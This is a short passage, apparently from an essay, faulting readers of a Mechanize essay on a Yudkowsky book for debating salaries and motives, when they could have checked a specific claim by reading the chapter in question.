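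The readers of the Mechanize essay mostly failed the second test. They wrote dozens of comments about salaries, billionaires and what Yudkowsky's endorsement would be worth to an AI company. Partway through, one of them regretted that only one comment so far had dealt with the essay's substance. Yet readers could have checked parts of the essay without knowing what anybody earned. For example, the founders had written that the chapter containing the book's main argument presents effectively no empirical research. Anyone with a copy could have checked that by reading the chapter, which would have taken an hour.
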